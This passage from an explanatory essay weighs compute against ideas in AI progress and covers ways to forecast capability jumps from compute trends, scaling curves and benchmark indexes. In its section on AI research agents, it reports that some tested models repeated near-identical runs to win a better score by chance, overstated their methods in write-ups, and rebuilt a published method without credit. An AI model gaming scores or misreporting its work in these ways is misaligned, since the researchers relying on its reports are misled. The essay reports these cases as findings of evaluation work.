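DeepSeek fits less well with the idea that scarce compute pushes developers towards methods for small compute budgets. Josephson found that its most valuable innovations work best at scale, even though US export controls restricted its access to the best chips. Josephson also notes that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. But the shortage was only relative, because DeepSeek still had thousands of chips and good reason to expect more.

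An experiment could settle more than these comparisons can. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute to find out how far one can replace the other. An earlier attempt to estimate this from changes in prices was inconclusive. The experiment would be expensive with human researchers, so the paper suggests using AI agents. To test directed technical change as well, some teams would need to know that their compute will stay fixed for years.

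### Can more experiments replace an idea?

Experiments with AI agents can also test whether compute can substitute for human ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Each had to invent a post-training method that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

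On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Comparing scores after similar training times and leaving out gains from repeated runs reduced this to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

If the chips were H100s running at a third of their peak speed, the budget of 3,000 hours would provide about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 90 times the compute used in the published experiments for the transformer. Both models wasted part of it. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Their write-ups then overstated how useful and original the methods were.

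Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

For these models and this problem, thousands of dollars of compute did not make up for what human researchers had contributed. The test can't show whether ten or a hundred times as much would have been enough, because Epoch AI reported only one budget. The test also compares two AI attempts with one human success that was chosen after it had worked. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same 3,000 hours and starting point, and count how many matched SDPO.

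Other tests give some idea of what extra spending buys. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, developed a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the amount of money at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. It applied the measure to the task of speeding up the training of a small GPT-2-style model, where each 1% gain costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The ag    data come from a single run, so the exact point where gains levelled off is uncertain, but they suggest that the agents had used up the easy ideas and that more of the same search would have added little.

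The company Prime Intellect gave a similar task to several models, again without internet access. None found a fundamentally new method, and the best ingredients all resembled published ones. The quality of the model doing the research mattered a great deal. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, and Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were far ahead of the others.

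Open-ended questions are harder still. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, according to the papers' original authors.

Anthropic is more hopeful about problems that a program can grade. Its researchers argue that running thousands of agents in parallel could compress months of human research into hours. They chose a problem scored from 0 to 1 by how much of a strong model's ability survives when a weaker model supervises its training. An agent can try many ideas on such a problem and keep whatever scores best, although the experience with Sol and Fable 5 shows that the score must be hard to improve by luck.

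These results may soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Laboratories are already spending more compute on AI labour. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents begin to produce good ideas reliably, laboratories will be able to get more ideas by using more compute, and the two explanations for breakthroughs will become much harder to separate.

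## Forecasting jumps from trends in compute and capability

If AI methods start to work when enough compute becomes available, a forecaster who knows how much a method needs should be able to predict roughly when it will work. The calculation is easy, but estimating how much compute a method needs is much harder, and forecasters can't measure this for a method nobody has thought of.

### From a threshold to a range of dates

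A threshold forecast has four steps:

1. Choose an input that the method depends on, such as training compute.
2. Estimate the enabling threshold from small experiments or failed attempts, and express it as a range.
3. Project the input forward from its present level.
4. Find the dates when the input will reach the bottom and the top of the range.

If the top of the range is R times the bottom and the input grows g-fold a year, the input reaches the top ln R / ln g years after it reaches the bottom.

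Suppose small experiments suggest that a training method will become useful between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimates that training compute for leading language models grows 5-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At the central rate, the largest run would reach 10²⁸ FLOP around May 2027 and 10³⁰ in early 2030. Using the whole interval widens the forecast to between March 2027 and the start of 2031.

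The width of the window depends heavily on which input the forecaster chooses. The table assumes a threshold that is uncertain by a factor of 100:

| Input | Growth a year | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, leading data-centre chips | 1.3× | 18 years |
| Performance per dollar, average AI chip bought since 2023 | 1.49× | 11.5 years |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5× | 5.0 years |
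| Training compute, notable models, 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 3.3 years |
| Training compute, leading language models since 2020 | 5× | 2.9 years |
| Effective compute, 4.1× with a threefold gain in efficiency | 12.3× | 1.8 years |
| Effective compute, 5× with a tenfold gain in efficiency | 50× | 1.2 years |

The lowest rate comes from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. Epoch AI based estimates of this kind on each leading chip's price at release, including a share of the price of the server around it. The 49% rate covers what buyers bought, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which would put the window between 9 and 15 years. The rates for chip sales and for leading language models come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The 4.1-fold rate comes from an earlier Epoch AI analysis and has an interval of 3.7 to 4.6.

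Growth in efficiency is the least certain of these figures. The threefold rate is close to the older estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, threefold now looks too conservative, and the best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Combined with 5-fold growth in training compute, that range gives a window of ten months to two years.

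Price is a more useful input for forecasting when a capability will become cheap enough for ordinary use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models. At that rate, a system that costs a hundred times too much would become affordable in two to three years.

### Projecting the input

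Training compute has been fairly predictable so far. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and projected growth of 4- to 5-fold a year to the largest models of 2023. The projection for GPT-4's release date was 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4 is estimated to have taken 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra, the projection was 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁵.

That test uses a growth rate fitted partly to the models whose compute it predicts. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had only the earlier data, which showed growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest. Those rates would have put the largest model of March 2023 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The actual figure is within that range, but the range is wide enough to add about a year and a half to the uncertainty of any forecast date.

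Most of the growth comes from rising spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chips improve about 1.5-fold, which multiply to roughly 5-fold growth. A forecast that assumes 5-fold growth is therefore mainly a forecast of what companies will be willing to spend. If spending stopped rising, growth would drop to the rate of chip improvement, and the window in the example would lengthen from three years to more than eleven.

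Several limits may slow growth before then. According to Epoch AI, training runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027, when extending them further will stop making economic sense. Once runs stop lengthening, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold unless companies add chips faster. The leading laboratories have also increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI points out that this cannot continue once they hold most of the world's compute. Their growth would then depend on the total supply of chips, which has been growing 2.5-fold a year.

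Forecasters get some warning because very large data centres take about two years to build, so construction already under way limits how much compute anyone can have in the near future. But companies may not use the chips they have for one big training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each main GPT release had been about a hundred times larger than the one before. Had GPT-5 followed that pattern, it would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute than it had for GPT-5's predecessor, so a forecaster who expected a method needing 10²⁷ FLOP to arrive with GPT-5 would have been wrong.

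### Why fast growth makes the claim harder to test

Fast growth narrows the forecast, but it also makes the compute explanation harder to test. Suppose the explanation is false, and new methods arrive at times unrelated to compute. A historian later finds that one of them would have worked with a hundredth of the compute that the winning team used. If the relevant input grew 1.3-fold a year, the method arrived 18 years after there was enough compute for it, which counts against the explanation. If the input grew 12.3-fold a year, the lag was under two years, and the method seems to have arrived promptly even though the surplus of compute was the same.

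With inputs growing this fast, almost any success comes soon after some plausible threshold, so a short lag in the 2020s is much weaker evidence than one in the 1990s. On the hardware trend that Cireşan and colleagues gave, a three-year lag means that researchers had four to eight times the compute they needed, compared with 69 times if compute grows 4.1-fold a year.

A better approach would be to measure the surplus directly, as the ratio of the compute available when the method succeeded to the minimum it needed. People have tested image classifiers and chess programs with less compute, but have rarely done this for recent language models. Forecasters could also publish the compute threshold in FLOP along with the date, because a forecast with only a date can come true for the wrong reason, as happened with Go.

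### How steady progress produces a sudden score

Even when compute grows smoothly, a test score may stay near zero for years and then rise sharply. One reason is that errors build up over the steps of a task, which also keeps a weak base model's pass rate low. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability qⁿ.

Suppose a model starts with a 10% chance of error at each step and its successors halve that every year:

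| Year | Error per step | Success, 100 steps | Success, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 28% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 53% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 73% | 53% |

On a test of a hundred such tasks, the first two models would probably score 0 or 1. Those scores alone would not reveal the coming rise, but someone who measured errors per step would see the error rate halving and could forecast a score near 50% three years ahead. Doubling the length of the task delays the curve by one year and barely changes its shape, so results on short tasks can also help predict when models will succeed on long ones.

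The calculation fails if the steps differ greatly in difficulty. If a task has 99 easy steps and one that the model cannot do, the score stays at zero however reliable the model becomes at the easy ones, and the average error cannot be used to predict when the model will manage the hard one.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that apparent jumps in language models come from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind, and that a continuous measure, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, would show smooth improvement. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used a continuous measure on two standard tests and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. So the scoring explains some jumps but not all. People also often care about the all-or-nothing result, since a program that is 95% correct may not run.

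### Small boards that predict large ones

The best controlled evidence that thresholds can be predicted comes from the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped grid, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so a researcher can make the problem harder by changing only the board's size.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with DeepMind's AlphaZero method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The smallest network had a single unit, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 units. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training, played them against each other and set their Elo ratings so that perfect play scored zero. The whole project took about 500 hours of training on gaming graphics cards.

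On every board, the best rating for a given amount of compute stayed at the level of random play until compute reached a certain threshold. It then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. In the range where ratings rose, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games.

The threshold for any improvement over random play rose about fourfold with each step up in board size, and the compute for perfect play rose sevenfold. Jones's fitted line for the rising part is approximately

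Elo = 510 × log₁₀ C − 430 × (board size) − 4,400

Setting Elo to zero gives about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP for perfect play on a 6 × 6 board. Each one-step increase in board size multiplies that by 7, so a 9 × 9 board, three steps larger, would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The fourfold figure is less reliable than the sevenfold one. Jones's separate fit for random play falls by 270 points with each increase in board size, and with that value in the equation, the lower threshold rises only about twofold each time. Over the six steps from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, twofold and fourfold growth differ by a factor of 64.

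Curves that Jones fitted only to small boards predicted the results on larger boards well, and each board added to the fit greatly reduced the remaining error. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and each step up in board size requires seven times as much compute for perfect play, then perfect play would come within reach on one more board size about every 17 months. Jones also looked for sudden spikes that might occur when a network discovered some key insight, and found none.

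In Jones's experiments, compute during play could substitute for compute during training. For each tenfold increase in training compute, Jones could cut search during play about 15-fold without losing strength. So a forecaster who projects only training compute may miss a jump that comes from a trained system using more compute when it runs, as o1 did.

Hex is an unusually regular case, with simple rules, a method already known to work, and a fixed performance ceiling set by perfect play. Performance scales less regularly in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* describes cases in which larger AlphaZero networks played worse. This happened in games where endgame positions are among the most common, and the larger networks improved on those at the expense of more important early positions.

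### Two forecasts for Go

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the designers of Deep Blue, made a threshold forecast for Go in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). He expected a machine to reach world-champion strength within ten years, building on the same brute-force search that had beaten Kasparov at chess.

Hsu's reasoning followed the four steps closely. Go offers about 200 moves a turn, so looking twelve moves ahead without shortcuts means examining 4 × 10²⁷ sequences. Hsu argued that combining two methods of pruning would cut this number to its fourth root, 200³ or 8 million, which is fewer than the roughly 4 billion sequences that Deep Blue's kind of search needed in chess. The program would still have to judge the final positions. Hsu thought that working out which stones would survive in each one might mean examining between 1,000 and 1,000,000 further positions, even after reusing results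 from other parts of the search.

A Go machine would therefore need up to a million times Deep Blue's speed. Hsu thought three gains could together provide this speedup. A single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, using 480 of them together would give at least another factor of 100, and ten years of Moore's law would provide the final factor of 100.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years later, so Hsu was nearly right about the date, but he was wrong about the method. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, and used its computing power for neural networks that took billions of operations to assess each position. Hsu's threshold applied to a machine that nobody built, so it probably matched the date of AlphaGo by luck.

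Hsu's own figures also make the date less certain than it seems. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions a second, or 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough. The chips of 2007 could already have reached 10,000 times Deep Blue's speed. On that estimate, the obstacle was money and design work, and waiting for better chips would have achieved little. Hsu began the article with a warning example from 1957, when the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that chess programs would surpass people within ten years, though they took forty.

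In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake the best human players in about four years. His predicted date was about a year too early. He didn't need a theory of how programs would improve, because the trend already included the effect of new methods arriving at their usual rate.

The forecast depended on when and how Yamashita measured the trend. Progress slowed after 2011, so applying the same method in 2014 would have given a later, less accurate date. Measuring progress by handicap would also have changed the forecast. Programs beat professionals with nine handicap stones in 2008 and four in 2014, and a straight line through those two results reaches an even game around 2019. Experts who relied on judgement also disagreed. Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, thought victory was perhaps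 a decade away, while in early 2015 the games researcher Michael Bowling said it would take five years at most.

People remember forecasts that came true, so two accurate forecast dates for one game do not show that either approach is reliable. Yamashita's approach is easier to learn from, though, because he extrapolated the thing that actually happened.

### Predicting scores from other scores

Newer methods extend Yamashita's kind of forecasting from Go to language models, with more data and some account of why scores rise. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the results of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard tests. A family is a set of models of different sizes trained in the same way. Three underlying measures of ability accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the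 most important accounted for nearly 80% on its own.

Within each model family, ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues then used an S-shaped curve to relate ability to the score on a harder task.

Ruan and colleagues tested the curves by fitting them to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicting the results of 30 larger ones. Their examples included four abilities that other researchers had described as appearing suddenly, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. With so many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves, and the fits to weaker models predicted where stronger ones would start to improve sharply. The team also published its fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models,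 which is a fairer test than most in this field. The predictions held up well on the tasks they show.

Training compute alone was a much worse predictor. This counts against the simplest version of the compute explanation, in which a capability appears at the same number of FLOP in every model. The score follows ability, which can differ greatly between two models trained with equal compute.

The method works only if some models already do slightly better than chance. It also predicts one score from other scores, so it can estimate how capable a model must be for a jump to occur, but not when such a model will exist.

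Snell and colleagues dealt with the harder case in which every available model is still at chance. They found that *fine-tuning*, or further training on examples of the task, makes the score take off in weaker models, and that more examples move the take-off point further. They described the shift with the formula

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

E is the pretraining loss at which the score starts to rise after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, α and c are constants fitted to the data. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt predicts E for a model without fine-tuning.

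Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions fell well within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. They then left out the most advanced versions to see how early the method would have worked:

| Test | Reach in compute | Reach at 5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3× | 11 months |
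| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9× | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3× | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9× | 5 months |

These forecasts do not extend far ahead. For tasks on which performance has already begun to rise sharply, OpenAI has predicted results from models with a thousandth of the compute, a gap equal to more than four years of growth at the same rate. The method behind the shorter forecasts was also inconsistent, since one GSM8K prediction failed although an earlier one, made with less data, had succeeded.

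The standard for success was also generous. In a separate example, Snell and colleagues forecast that Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Growing to 325 billion from the largest existing version, which had 70 billion, would lower the loss by 0.15. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to almost a factor of three in model size, though most of their actual errors were smaller. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because Meta never trained a larger model on the same data.

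### An index of capability

Single tests soon become too easy, which makes long trends hard to follow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model with capability C scores

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a test of difficulty D, where α is larger for tests whose questions are all about equally hard. When C equals D, the score is 50%. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

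The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. On a test with α = 6, a model half a unit below the test's difficulty scores 5%, and one half a unit above it scores 95%. Steady progress at that rate would therefore raise scores from 5% to 95% in less than two years.

A forecaster needs to know the threshold D to predict when such a rise will happen, but D is least certain before the rise, when a forecast would be most useful. Ho and colleagues warn that their estimates for the newest and hardest tests are probably too high, because few models have scored well enough on them to show where the curve turns upwards.

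Ho and colleagues also checked what a straight-line forecast from their index would have predicted in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared. It fell slightly short of the next year's results. The error has probably grown since then, because a forecast with too low a slope falls further behind each year. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that its index, which uses a different scale, had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecast that stayed at the slower rate would have been about 16 points too low after two years, which is more than two and a half years of progress at that rate.

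Ho and colleagues built a detector for sudden accelerations in the index and tested it on simulated data. It detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. In the real data, it found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold, just under their twofold threshold. It dated the change to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. Either the date is imprecise or something other than reasoning models had already begun to speed up progress.

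By late 2026 Epoch AI had added indexes for particular fields, including cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* uses the cybersecurity index to compare models that anyone can download with closed models. The best downloadable model had reached the level of the closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that gap lasts, today's best cyber abilities should be freely available in six to seven months. This simple forecast works because somebody has already shown that those abilities are possible.

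### Methods that nobody has invented

Jones, Ruan and Snell all predicted how a known method would perform with more compute or better models. Before 2024, forecasters could have made a similar prediction about reinforcement learning for reasoning by tracking base models' pass rates. Threshold forecasts are probably most useful in such cases, when a method is known but does not yet work.

A forecaster cannot test a small version of a method that does not exist yet, and can only guess how long such discoveries take. Suppose they take five years on average, with the same chance of success each year. There is then a 90% chance that the wait will be between three months and fifteen years. If chips improved 1.3-fold a year and nothing else changed, a hundredfold uncertainty about the compute the method needs would add a window of 18 years, so better estimates of that threshold would improve the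 forecast a lot. If compute grew 5-fold a year, that window would be under three years. Nearly all the uncertainty would then be about the discovery, and further work on input trends would hardly improve the forecast.

Extrapolating a general index partly avoids the problem, since the trend already includes the effects of past discoveries. The extrapolation fails when a new discovery changes the slope. The index's history contains one clear change of that kind, far too few to estimate how often to expect another.

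A forecaster can still combine the two kinds of uncertainty. In the example of a method that needs between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ FLOP, compute reaches the middle of the range in late 2028. If every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that enough compute exists by then. If there is also a 60% chance that somebody has found the method, the chance of a jump by that date is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. This calculation assumes that discovery is independent of compute. It probably isn't, because the chips that make a large training run possible are also used for the experiments that lead to the method.
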